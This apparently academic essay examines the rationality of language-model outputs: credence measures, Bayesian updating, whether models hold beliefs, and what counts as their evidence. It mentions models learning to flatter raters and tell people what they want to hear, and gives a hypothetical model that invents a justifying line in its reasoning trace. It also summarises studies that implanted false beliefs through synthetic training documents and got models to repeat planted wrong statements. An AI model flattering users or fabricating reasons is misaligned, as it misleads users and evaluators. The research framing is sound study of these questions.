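# Evaluating the Rationality of Language Model Outputs

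## Outputs, credences and evidence in a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them questions. Anyone who checks an answer will usually ask whether it is true. They can also ask whether it is rational, which means, roughly, whether it was the right answer to give on the information available. A doctor who correctly reads a mislabelled scan may reach a false diagnosis without any fault in the reasoning, and a lucky guess may be true with no reasoning behind it.

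Philosophers drew that distinction with people in mind. Applying it to a language model requires knowing something about how the model produces answers, because it is not obvious what corresponds to the doctor's scan or the doctor's confidence.

A tourist asks a model whether a certain museum opens on Mondays. The software around the model runs a web search and inserts a page that lists Monday as an opening day. The model answers "Yes", although most of the text about the museum in its training data lists it as closed on Mondays.

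### From context to answer

Before the question reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which may be one token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing". A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.

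The context is all the text that the model has received or written in the current session. Here it holds the tourist's question, the retrieved page and any standing instructions from the developer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how the model processes this text. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks, each of which revises a token's list according to the surrounding tokens. The output of the last block is turned into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step rescales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The rescaled scores are the model's estimates of how likely each token is to come next.

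To produce text, the software holds a weighted lottery among the tokens, adds the winner to the context and runs the whole computation again. Keeling and Street use the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw might yield "David" and the next one, now with "David" in the context, "Fincher". The probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

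where x is the context and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. If "David" has a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" after it 0.8, the two-token answer has 0.72. Long answers get low probabilities for no other reason than their length: fifty words at 0.8 apiece come to about 0.000014.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or working notes in ordinary language, before they answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) treats an output as a pair, a trace and an answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so every probability for the answer depends on it. For example, a model that has just written that the museum's page is newer than its training data is likely to assign a higher probability to "Yes" than it would have without that line.

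### How training sets the weights

The computation uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Pre-training gives them their first useful values. Engineers start with random weights and run the network over a very large body of text. At each position, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for 0.9. Training lowers the average penalty. Llama 3's pre-training used more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues.

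This penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so an old guidebook with the wrong opening hours pulls the weights toward its wording just as a correct one would. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can afterwards produce from its weights, without finding it in the context. For the museum, this knowledge mostly points to "closed".

Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the tourist's question, a base model might simply add another question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later training, gives the usual order of the stages that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning then moves it toward answers that people prefer, or that a smaller network trained to predict those preferences scores highly. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where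 a program can check the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests.

These stages reward different things, but none directly rewards good use of evidence. The network that stands in for human judges scores flattery and padding too highly. A checking program scores the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* notes that this kind of training reinforces any trace that ends in a correct answer. A trace with two errors that cancel out therefore earns the same reward as a sound argument.

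The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. If the museum had changed its hours in August, the new hours could affect the model's answer only through the context. So the page influences the "Yes" through the context and the old guidebooks influence it through the weights, and this difference matters a good deal for how we describe the model's evidence.

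### What an evaluator can judge

An evaluator can judge only the word the tourist sees, asking whether "Yes" was a rational output, or can also examine the internal state, the lists of numbers that the blocks computed while producing that word. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two notions of rationality that reflect this difference. On the "deflationary" notion, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, however it does so. On the "representational" notion, rationality depends on whether the behaviour arose in the proper way from internal states that represent the world.

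Whether a language model has internal states that are open to this sort of criticism is a separate dispute, but researchers can at least access the states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had the open-weights model Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its own short answers. They then took the internal state at the position just after an answer the model was unsure of and copied it into a run where the model had been confident. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer in that run were unchanged.

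We can also evaluate the model as a whole, by its tendencies over many questions. People call agents rational as well as individual beliefs and acts, and a model's tendencies are the nearest thing it has to an agent's character. A claim about how a model tends to answer is a claim about certain weights in a certain set-up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with identical weights but different safeguards, so Fable blocks some requests that Mythos will answer. Surrounding software can even change the quality of the work. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong proof. Rethlas, a program that has GPT-5.5 write and check proofs in a loop, reached a correct one in 44 minutes.

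### Three ways to read a credence

A "Yes" alone doesn't show how confident the model is. Philosophers use the term "credence" for a degree of confidence in a claim, measured from 0 to 1.

The network's own probabilities look like a ready-made measure. They attach to tokens, though, and not to claims: a probability of 0.72 on "Yes" is an estimate of how a text will go on. Hofweber and colleagues propose to bridge the gap by asking the model whether a claim p is the case and comparing its assent with its dissent. In the simplest version,

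credence in p = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "Yes", 0.08 to "No" and the remaining 0.20 to openings that give neither answer, such as "According". Its credence that the museum opens on Mondays is then 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90.

An evaluator can also ask the model for a number, and the model might write "75%". This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose, as Kumaran and colleagues point out. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the question 100 times in fresh sessions, let the model reason before each answer, and count how many runs end in "Yes", which might be 60.

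The three methods therefore give the same model a credence of 0.90, 0.75 or 0.60 in the same claim. A travel app that displayed only answers above 0.8 would display this one if its developers used token probabilities, but not if they used either of the other methods. The numbers are invented, but a real model could produce a similar spread. If every run answered straight after the same text, the share of samples giving this answer would settle near its token probability. With reasoning traces, each run writes different notes before answering, so the share of samples averages over all those notes, whereas the 0.90 comes from a context with no notes.

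Real gaps can be larger. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, scoring the answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities so that longer answers would not score lower just because of their length. The same answers averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The average score after the bare question was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, while the average after the original prompt was above that share in all 20.

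In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that changing the prompt doesn't solve the underlying problem. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that imitates text will give "heads" whatever share the word has in sentences about coins, which need not be 60%. A model trained to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should put all its probability on "heads", because always predicting heads is right 60% of the time and no other policy does better. Each model does what it was trained to do, but neither token probability is a good estimate of the chance of heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the sound method is to have the model state the probability in its output.

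The Gemma experiments give some support for this, since the internal state after the answer accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. A stated number therefore reflects more than how probable the wording was. But it is still sampled text that can change between runs, and a model could state well-judged numbers merely by imitating people who do. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but also see a distinct possibility that no current technique tracks them. For now, a figure for a model's credence means little without the method used to obtain it.

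### Bayes' rule

New information should change a credence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the rule as the standard for judging how language models revise their probabilities. The rule combines a prior, which is the credence before the new information, with two likelihoods: how probable the information would be if the claim were true, and if it were false. The result is the updated credence, called the posterior.

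posterior = (prior × likelihood if true) / (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false)

Suppose the prior probability that the museum opens on Mondays is 0.5. Suppose also that a page of this kind would list Monday with probability 0.8 if the museum does open then, and with probability 0.2 if it does not, since some pages are out of date. If the page lists Monday, the posterior is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Among 100 museums, half of them open on Mondays, 40 of the open ones and 10 of the closed ones would list Monday, so a visitor who relies on a Monday listing would be right 40 times in 50. Conditionalization is the further rule that one should adopt this posterior as one's new credence after seeing the listing.

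The final credence depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.1, which the old guidebooks might suggest, the same page raises the credence only to about 0.31, so "No" is the better bet. People disagree about whether a model's training text should count in this calculation at all and, if so, whether it should count as prior or as evidence.

### Whether the answer is true, supported or typical

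Suppose the retrieved page is out of date and the museum is closed on Mondays. Then the answer "yes" is false, but the evidence may still support it if a museum's own page outweighs older text by other people.

Now suppose the page is correct, but the model answers "Yes" to every question about opening hours. Here the answer is true and the evidence may well support it, but the next tourist should not trust the model. Conversely, a model that nearly always handles its sources well may once read the wrong row of a badly formatted table, and that mistake is weak evidence about how it tends to answer.

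In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran what amounts to the museum case on 450 factual questions, many of them about films and books. A sentence with a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong director, preceded each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. These results are very poor for truth, but they could be excellent or poor for following the evidence, depending on how much weight a single unsourced sentence deserves against what the model learned in training.

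The experiment also gives evidence of tendencies that a single "Yes" about a museum would not have revealed. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model's own earlier answer was in the conversation and the wrong sentence was presented as a new source that disagreed with it. Telling the models to use their own knowledge lowered the rates further, to between 6% and 71% across five models.

*Ambiguous Rationality* (Williamson 2017) distinguishes two standards of rationality for human belief, which can also be used to judge a language model's output itself. On the evidence-matching standard, an output is rational if and only if the model's evidence supports it. On the dispositional standard, an output is rational if and only if a system disposed to follow its evidence would give that output in the same circumstances with the same evidence.

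The two standards usually agree because a well-disposed system will normally output what its evidence supports. They can give different verdicts when a disposition fails to show itself, as when a fragile vase in bubble wrap survives a knock. The dispositional standard also doesn't depend on the tendencies of the model that actually produced the output. The model that answers "Yes" to everything meets both standards in the museum case, provided that the evidence supports "Yes" and a well-disposed system would have given the same answer.

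## Whether standards of rationality apply to language models at all

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. Something is irrational if it breaks norms of rationality that apply to it. For example, a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational. Something is arational if those norms don't apply to it at all. Their example is a toaster, which malfunctions when it burns the bread but isn't irrational. A language model that answers "Yes" to every question about opening hours could be either. If it is arational, calling its answers irrational is a category mistake, however bad they are.

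Whether standards of rationality apply to language models matters little under the deflationary notion of rationality, which even a toaster that browns bread evenly would presumably satisfy. The dispute concerns the representational notion, which also covers the states behind the behaviour. A model can meet or fail that standard only if it has the right kind of states, and Hofweber and colleagues examine belief as that kind.

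### Belief and the standard of truth

Hofweber and colleagues find it too simple to argue that language models have beliefs because they have knowledge. The argument is that a model can name the capital of France, so it knows the capital, and whoever knows something believes it. But we can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed in the night, even though the snow knows nothing about animals. A model might likewise only carry information.

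Their own argument starts from the contested assumption that a model's internal states represent the world. That is not enough for belief, because imagining also involves representation. If I imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant when I'm not, nothing has gone wrong, but if I believe it, my belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for belief.

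Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to match the training text, so in a model with no further training, an internal state does its job if it improves the predictions. Suppose the guidebooks in that text all repeat an old error, that the museum is closed on Mondays. A state that represents the museum as closed on Mondays will be false, but it will predict the guidebooks very well, so by the standard of pre-training there is nothing wrong with it. The same holds for a whole world model, an internal representation of the things and people behind the text. A true world model will often help with prediction, but a simpler, false one would be better by this standard if it predicted better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that purely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

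Later training can change the standard. When engineers adjust a model's weights toward answers that people rate highly, those ratings may depend partly on truthfulness. Truth then becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, so they can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues mention that connecting the model to a camera or pre-training it on text selected for being true could have the same effect. Text that happens to be true isn't enough, because the standard depends on what a state is for, not on what it achieves by luck.

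Betz and Richardson pre-trained models on carefully designed synthetic text and argue that these models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. Coherent outputs don't show that the states behind them have truth as their standard, so the result doesn't refute the claim about pre-trained models, although it appears to. Hofweber and colleagues could accept the measurements and still ask what the designers selected the text for.

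### The Minimal Assent Connection

Beliefs come in degrees, and applying norms to those degrees requires numbers. Hofweber and colleagues get these numbers from next-token probabilities through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Its full version counts every way of agreeing or disagreeing, while the formula given earlier is a shortcut that compares only "Yes" with "No".

Suppose someone asks a model "Is it the case that the museum opens on Mondays?" and the model assigns these probabilities to its possible replies:

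| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" or "indeed" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "never" | 0.03 |
| Replies that do neither | 0.25 |

The probability of "Yes" alone, 0.50, is too low to serve as the credence, because the model can agree in other words. Adding those gives 0.60, which is still too low, because a quarter of the probability went to replies that avoid the question. The definition therefore compares assent with dissent and leaves out the rest:

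cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent when the model is asked whether p, and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. The shortcut gives 0.50 / 0.62, or about 0.81.

Replies such as "I am quite sure that it does" don't count toward the total. Hofweber and colleagues want to judge a model's expressions of confidence against its credence, which would be partly circular if those expressions had helped determine the credence. They also point out that the method captures only revealed belief. If a model could lie, in the sense of answering contrary to what it believes, the formula would give the wrong credence.

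The definition does not require a model's credences to be consistent with one another. If the same model has a credence of 0.40 that the museum does not open on Mondays, its credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.2. Hofweber and colleagues see no fault in that for a purely pre-trained model, because its task is to match training text that contradicts itself. For a model that aims at truth, they use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that relies on a measure of inaccuracy, such as the Brier score. This score, which is better when lower, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

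| Credences (opens, does not open) | Score if it opens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the museum does. Joyce showed that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are coherent credences that are more accurate whatever happens, so a system that aims at truth ought to be coherent. Whether actual models are coherent is a separate, empirical question.

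This conclusion covers only how credences fit together at one time. Hofweber and colleagues deny that conditionalization applies to current models, because they find it unclear what a model's evidence would be. Their examples of belief change are fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights, which engineers do to a model from outside. A model that revises its answer after a search puts the museum's page in its context looks much more like someone responding to evidence, and their argument gives no strong reason to deny that it is.

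### Does rewarding truth create an aim at truth?

The weakest step is the inference that a model rewarded for truthful answers has states with truth as their standard. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that human raters reward what they believe to be true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes raters as marking down answers that admit uncertainty and preferring fluent, confident ones. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe models as learning first to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear, with no direct pressure toward truth at either stage.

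A rater who doesn't know the museum's hours will give the same mark to a true "Yes" and an equally confident false one. True answers may still do better over many ratings, because raters catch some errors. But raters always reward answers for seeming true, and truth helps only when it makes an answer seem true. If the standard for a state comes from what training selected it for, then seeming true is at least as good a candidate for that standard as being true.

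A defender can reply that human beliefs are in much the same position. Natural selection favoured true beliefs only so far as they helped survival and reproduction, yet we still treat truth as the standard for human belief. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect link between reward and truth, but it doesn't show that the link ratings provide is good enough.

Some later training is linked more closely to truth, as when the reward depends on whether code passes its tests rather than on a rater's opinion. Bad code can pass tests, but that is harder than pleasing a rater with a bad answer. The case for truth as a standard is therefore stronger for a model's answers about code or arithmetic than for its answers about museums, and there may be no single verdict for the whole model.

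Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the aim of producing true text arises earlier, in pre-training. On their account, the people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say true things. Those intentions made the text largely true, which in turn led to a model that produces largely true text. They compare training to evolution, since weights that score well persist and weights that score badly fade. But hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection favoured hearts that pumped it, whereas pre-training favours a match with the text, whether the text is an encyclopedia or a novel. The writers' intentions may explain why the output is often true, but they don't make training select for truth.

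### Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT does not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts for norms of rationality to govern:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational: it fails to respond correctly to its evidence.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because a supposition that leads to both a claim and its denial must be false. It relies on two definitions from *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026). A subject is rational if and only if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if and only if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

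According to Stoljar and Zhang, ChatGPT would fail this test because the beliefs it starts from would always be about words, such as which tokens tend to follow which. The frequency of "open" near "Monday" is a fact about text, and concluding from it that a museum opens on Mondays confuses mentioning words with using them to talk about the world. They allow that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct, but only as inferences about tokens.

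One argument for the claim that thinkers are rational starts from an imagined thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. According to the argument, it would be better to deny that it thinks than to call it so badly irrational. The claim is only that thinkers are rational by and large, so the familiar experiments on human bias don't refute it.

### Replies about evidence

Cappelen and Dever maintain that language models do have evidence that justifies their beliefs. If you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and then ask what colour the car is, its evidence is what you told it. They also report a conversation about a bag of 1,000 marbles, 999 of them red and large and one blue and small. ChatGPT put its confidence that a randomly picked marble was red at 99.9%. When the user added that the marble was small, ChatGPT lowered the figure to 0%, as conditionalization requires.

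ChatGPT's evidence is harder to identify when nobody has told it the answer in the conversation. For example, it answers "Ulaanbaatar" when asked for the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever doubt that it was simply told this in its training text, since a network in training doesn't yet understand English, and a trained model rejects some of what the text contained. They suggest that its evidence is its own inclination to continue the text with "Ulaanbaatar". Similarly, a fluent speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical from how it sounds, and long exposure to the language makes that impression worth trusting. A model's inclinations also come from long exposure to text, including text about the world.

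This makes justification very easy to obtain. On their rough account of how a model forms beliefs, ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, and that inclination then serves as its evidence. Even a made-up citation would therefore have some support. Cappelen and Dever allow that this may be evidence only in an extended sense. The car example is better, and it is enough to raise a problem for Stoljar and Zhang, provided the model's state is about the car and not the word "car".

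An experiment with the board game Othello bears on that condition. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and it was wrong 1.7% of the time. A powerful enough probe might have reconstructed the board from the moves by itself, so Goldstein and Levinstein also rely on studies in which a model's internal states are edited to see whether the output changes. They conclude that the states affect what models produce.

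The Othello model received only tokens, yet it developed states that track the pieces. So a system that learns from tokens can represent things other than tokens, just as people can have beliefs about things other than light even though their vision starts from light on the retina. This removes the main reason for thinking that ChatGPT couldn't respond correctly to its evidence, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT does.

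### Replies about thinkers

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers are rational. To be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and inferring is a kind of thinking. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework, for example, does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would follow that it thinks.

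Cappelen and Dever make a related point about dogmatic people, who ignore contrary evidence but still have beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang can accept that, since a dogmatist still gets plenty of everyday inferences right. A similar response applies to the teacher's case. The pupil's other work shows what the pupil means, which lets the teacher recognise the mistake as an inference. If a system never drew a single correct conclusion, it would be hard to say why its states were about museums rather than something else. The claim that thinkers are rational is therefore fairly plausible in that extreme case, but the argument works only if ChatGPT is such a case.

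Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they are probably arational thinkers, neither rational nor irrational, that move from one idea to another by association. They identify associative thinking by what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel queasy at the smell, and learning that the real cause was poison on the fish won't stop the queasiness. Repeated harmless exposure might, and so might a new, pleasant association. They compare further pre-training to repeated exposure, and human ratings to attaching a reward or a punishment.

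Learning within a conversation is a difficult case for Gottlieb and colleagues' argument that language models only associate. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, a model will complete 4 with 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. They discount it because they think any beliefs a model has depend on its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. But Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in the activations, the temporary internal states that differ from one context to the next. If beliefs can exist there, reasons given in a conversation can change them, and Gottlieb and colleagues' argument loses its main support.

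### Newer models

Stoljar and Zhang's 2024 paper predates GPT-5.5 and its successors, and its abstract refers to ChatGPT without specifying a version. How much this matters depends on why one thinks ChatGPT responds badly to its evidence. If the reason is that a language model could only have beliefs about tokens, better performance would not affect the argument, because newer models still produce text token by token.

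If the failure Stoljar and Zhang describe is supposed to show in what the system does, newer models are strong evidence against it. GPT-5.5, working inside the Rethlas program, produced a proof about algebraic groups in which earlier statements support later ones. Reasoning traces also contain premises about museums and web pages, not just about words. Stoljar and Zhang could still deny that the written steps express beliefs, but they could no longer argue that correct steps are missing.

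Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They inferred a single hidden number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tried to use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that more capable models were generally more predictable. This supports attributing beliefs to the newest models, at least for prediction. It doesn't settle whether those models respond correctly to evidence, since someone who ignores evidence can also be predictable.

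### Scoring outputs without beliefs

Researchers can study the rationality of language models without first settling this dispute. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a talk on medical decisions by language models at which a listener objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. Researchers study human judgement despite this uncertainty.

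If a model gives a 75% probability that a museum opens on Mondays, the Brier score for that claim is 0.0625 if the museum does open on Mondays and 0.5625 if it doesn't. The calculation uses only the stated probability and whether the museum opens that day, so it can be done without assuming that the model has beliefs.

A more radical sceptic might deny that the model has stated a number at all. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues for the claim in its title, which implies that a chatbot's answer of "75%" to a question about a museum would mean nothing. But an evaluator can supply a meaning by reading the output as ordinary English, and then ask how accurate a person would be if they adopted it as their credence. Similarly, a hunter can read tracks in the snow as a sign that a fox passed, and be right or wrong, even though tracks aren't statements.

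If a language model had no beliefs, we could not justifiably criticise it as irrational. But we could say that its output was less accurate than another, or further from what the evidence supported, whether or not it had beliefs. In the museum example, "75%" is nearly right compared with the posterior of 0.8 that followed from an even prior, but far too confident compared with the 0.31 that followed when the old guidebooks set the prior.

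## What counts as a model's evidence

Whether "75%" was a good answer about the museum depended on whether the old guidebooks counted as part of the model's evidence. The two standards of rationality don't settle this, because both refer to the model's evidence and Williamson leaves each theorist to define "evidence".

Perception is the most obvious source of evidence for people, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that language models by themselves can't perceive anything. They add that including pictures in the training data wouldn't be enough, since a model that had learned from comic books would still lack a proper connection to the world. The remaining candidates for a model's evidence are the text in the context, the training data, what the weights retain of that data, whatever the model knows, and the model's own reasoning trace.

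### The text in the context

Many experimenters assume that a model's evidence is the text in its context. *BASIL* (2025), which measures how much models defer to their users, defines belief updating as the change in a model's stated probabilities when someone adds evidence to the prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also puts the evidence in the context.

Evaluators have a good reason besides convenience to treat the context as the model's evidence. The weights are the same for every user, so if two users get different answers, the difference must come from their contexts or from random sampling. The context is also the only part of the model's information that an evaluator can read in full.

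When someone asks a model for the capital of Mongolia without attaching any documents, nothing in the context favours "Ulaanbaatar" over "Oslo". Anyone who counts only the context as evidence must either call the right answer unsupported or attribute it to the model's prior.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, built models that get almost all their facts from the context. Before pre-training, they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184, so that the models couldn't link facts to names. Their software missed 10–13% of the names, but without a supporting passage the models still answered factual questions hardly better than chance. With passages from a Wikipedia search, one of these models scored 44.9 on a standard set of factual questions, against 35.7 for a matching model trained on ordinary text.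 It also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time against 11%.

Such a model would see a placeholder instead of the museum's name, so the guidebooks couldn't count as evidence against the page. Training would still matter, because that is how the model learned to read a table of opening hours, but that ability isn't evidence about any museum.

### The training data and what the weights retain

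A wider view counts both the context and every document the model was trained on as evidence. A historian's evidence includes archives read years ago, and most of a model's information came from its training text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes a language model as inductively inferred from its training instances, which makes the model resemble a theory and the text resemble data. In a paper on language models and scientific method, Pietsch adds that this induction needs text from as wide a range of contexts as possible. Variety is a familiar requirement for evidence, since many copies of one source are a poor basis for a general conclusion.

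A model can't recover most of what it was trained on. Suppose the museum announced in a single press release that it would open on Mondays. Training on that press release, one document among many millions, may have changed the weights too little for the model ever to reproduce its content. If the press release is part of the model's evidence, we would have to fault the model for failing to use information it can't retrieve.

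It seems fairer to count as evidence only the context and what the model's weights retain (its parametric knowledge). An evaluator can roughly measure parametric knowledge by asking the question without the page in the context. But the weights can retain a conclusion without retaining how well supported it was. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the conclusion the content of a belief and the amount of support its weight. For example, someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias should expect heads with probability 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head should move the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

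A model may be inclined to answer that a museum is closed because five hundred visitors independently reported it, or because five hundred websites copied one error. If the museum's own page lists it as open, the model should change its answer much more readily in the second case, even though the inclination may be equally strong in both.

Li and colleagues found that a model can predict as if it had seen certain evidence without holding that prediction as firmly as the evidence would warrant. They altered a model's internal state so that it predicted coin tosses as if it had seen a particular record of heads and tails. In two models with eight billion parameters, sixteen new tosses undid the installed prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. They changed temporary activations rather than trained parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment how often training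 has the same effect.

### Whatever the model knows

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything that person knows. On this view, a fact counts as a language model's evidence if the model knows it, whether it came from the prompt or from training. The rule also excludes falsehoods, which matters because engineers can deliberately put them into the weights.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted and trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. It mostly kept to the implanted claims even when told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. It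 abandoned absurd claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, more readily.

If training documents are evidence, the model had a lot of evidence for 450°F. That isn't absurd, since forged letters can mislead a careful historian. On Williamson's view, though, the model can't know that cakes bake at 450°F, because that is false. It can know at most that many documents give that figure.

To apply the view, we need to know when a model knows something. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted several standard philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about them. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use the definition based on true belief, which says that a model knows a fact if it consistently reproduces it. This definition is easy to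 test but too broad for Williamson's purposes, because a model could consistently repeat a lucky guess.

Strangely, this view implies that a model's evidence can differ even when its context, weights and computation are exactly the same. If the museum's page is correct, reading it may give the model the knowledge that the museum opens on Mondays, and that fact becomes part of its evidence. If the page is out of date, the evidence includes only that the page lists Monday. Someone would have to check whether the museum actually opens on Mondays to find out which evidence the model had.

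Williamson accepts that a person's evidence differs between the two cases, and he explains why this seems wrong. A person with good dispositions will form the same belief in both cases, so the belief is equally rational in both by the dispositional standard. We then infer that the evidence supports the belief equally in both cases, and from this that the evidence is the same. The first inference assumes that the dispositional standard always agrees with the standard of evidential support, which Williamson denies. His explanation removes one argument for identical evidence, but it doesn't make his view any easier for an evaluator to use.

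### The reasoning trace

The remaining candidate for evidence is text the model writes itself, such as its reasoning trace. Anyone who counts the whole context as evidence already counts this text, unless they restrict evidence to text from outside the model.

The coin experiments give the best reason to count a model's written reasoning as evidence. Li and colleagues gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of heads and tails or as totals. They then added new tosses and measured how many new tosses the old results were worth. For an ideal reasoner, the old results are worth 64 new tosses in either format. Without written reasoning, the full list was worth between 20 and 53, depending on the model, and the totals between 9 and 151. When models first wrote out the counts, the results were worth 58 to 67 in either format.

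Even when the model miscounted the heads, it answered in line with its count, but a miscount is not evidence about the coin. Similarly, the model looking up the museum might write "The page was updated last week" when nothing on the page indicates this. If we counted that line as evidence, the model could support any answer by first making up a reason.

We could count as evidence only the lines of a trace that follow from the model's other evidence. These lines add no new information, but they can still matter. Williamson gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. A perfect reasoner in 1900 would have proved it at once, but actual mathematicians had no proof, so he thinks believing it was presumably not rational for them. A sound trace is perhaps better understood as the reasoning that lets a model use its evidence than as more evidence.

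### One answer under each candidate

Suppose the model was trained on the museum's press release but can't reproduce it, while its weights retain the guidebooks' hours. The retrieved page lists Monday, the trace contains the invented line about the update, and the model answers "Yes". We can treat the answer as supported if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the museum is open on Monday.

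As before, the page raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.80 and a prior of 0.1 to 0.31. Suppose also that someone who had read both the press release and the guidebooks would start from a prior of 0.9, and that a freshly updated page would list Monday as an open day with probability 0.98 if the museum opens then and 0.02 if it doesn't.

| What counts as evidence | What it includes about Mondays | Credence it supports | Verdict on "Yes" |
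|---|---|---|---|
| Context, starting from an even prior | Page | 0.80 | Supported |
| Context, starting from the model's own prior | Page | 0.31 | Not supported |
| Training data and context | Guidebooks, press release, page | 0.97 | Supported |
| What the weights retain, and context | Guidebooks, page | 0.31 | Not supported |
| Knowledge, if the page is right | That the museum opens on Mondays | 1 | Supported |
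| Knowledge, if the page is out of date | What the guidebooks and the page list | 0.31 | Not supported |
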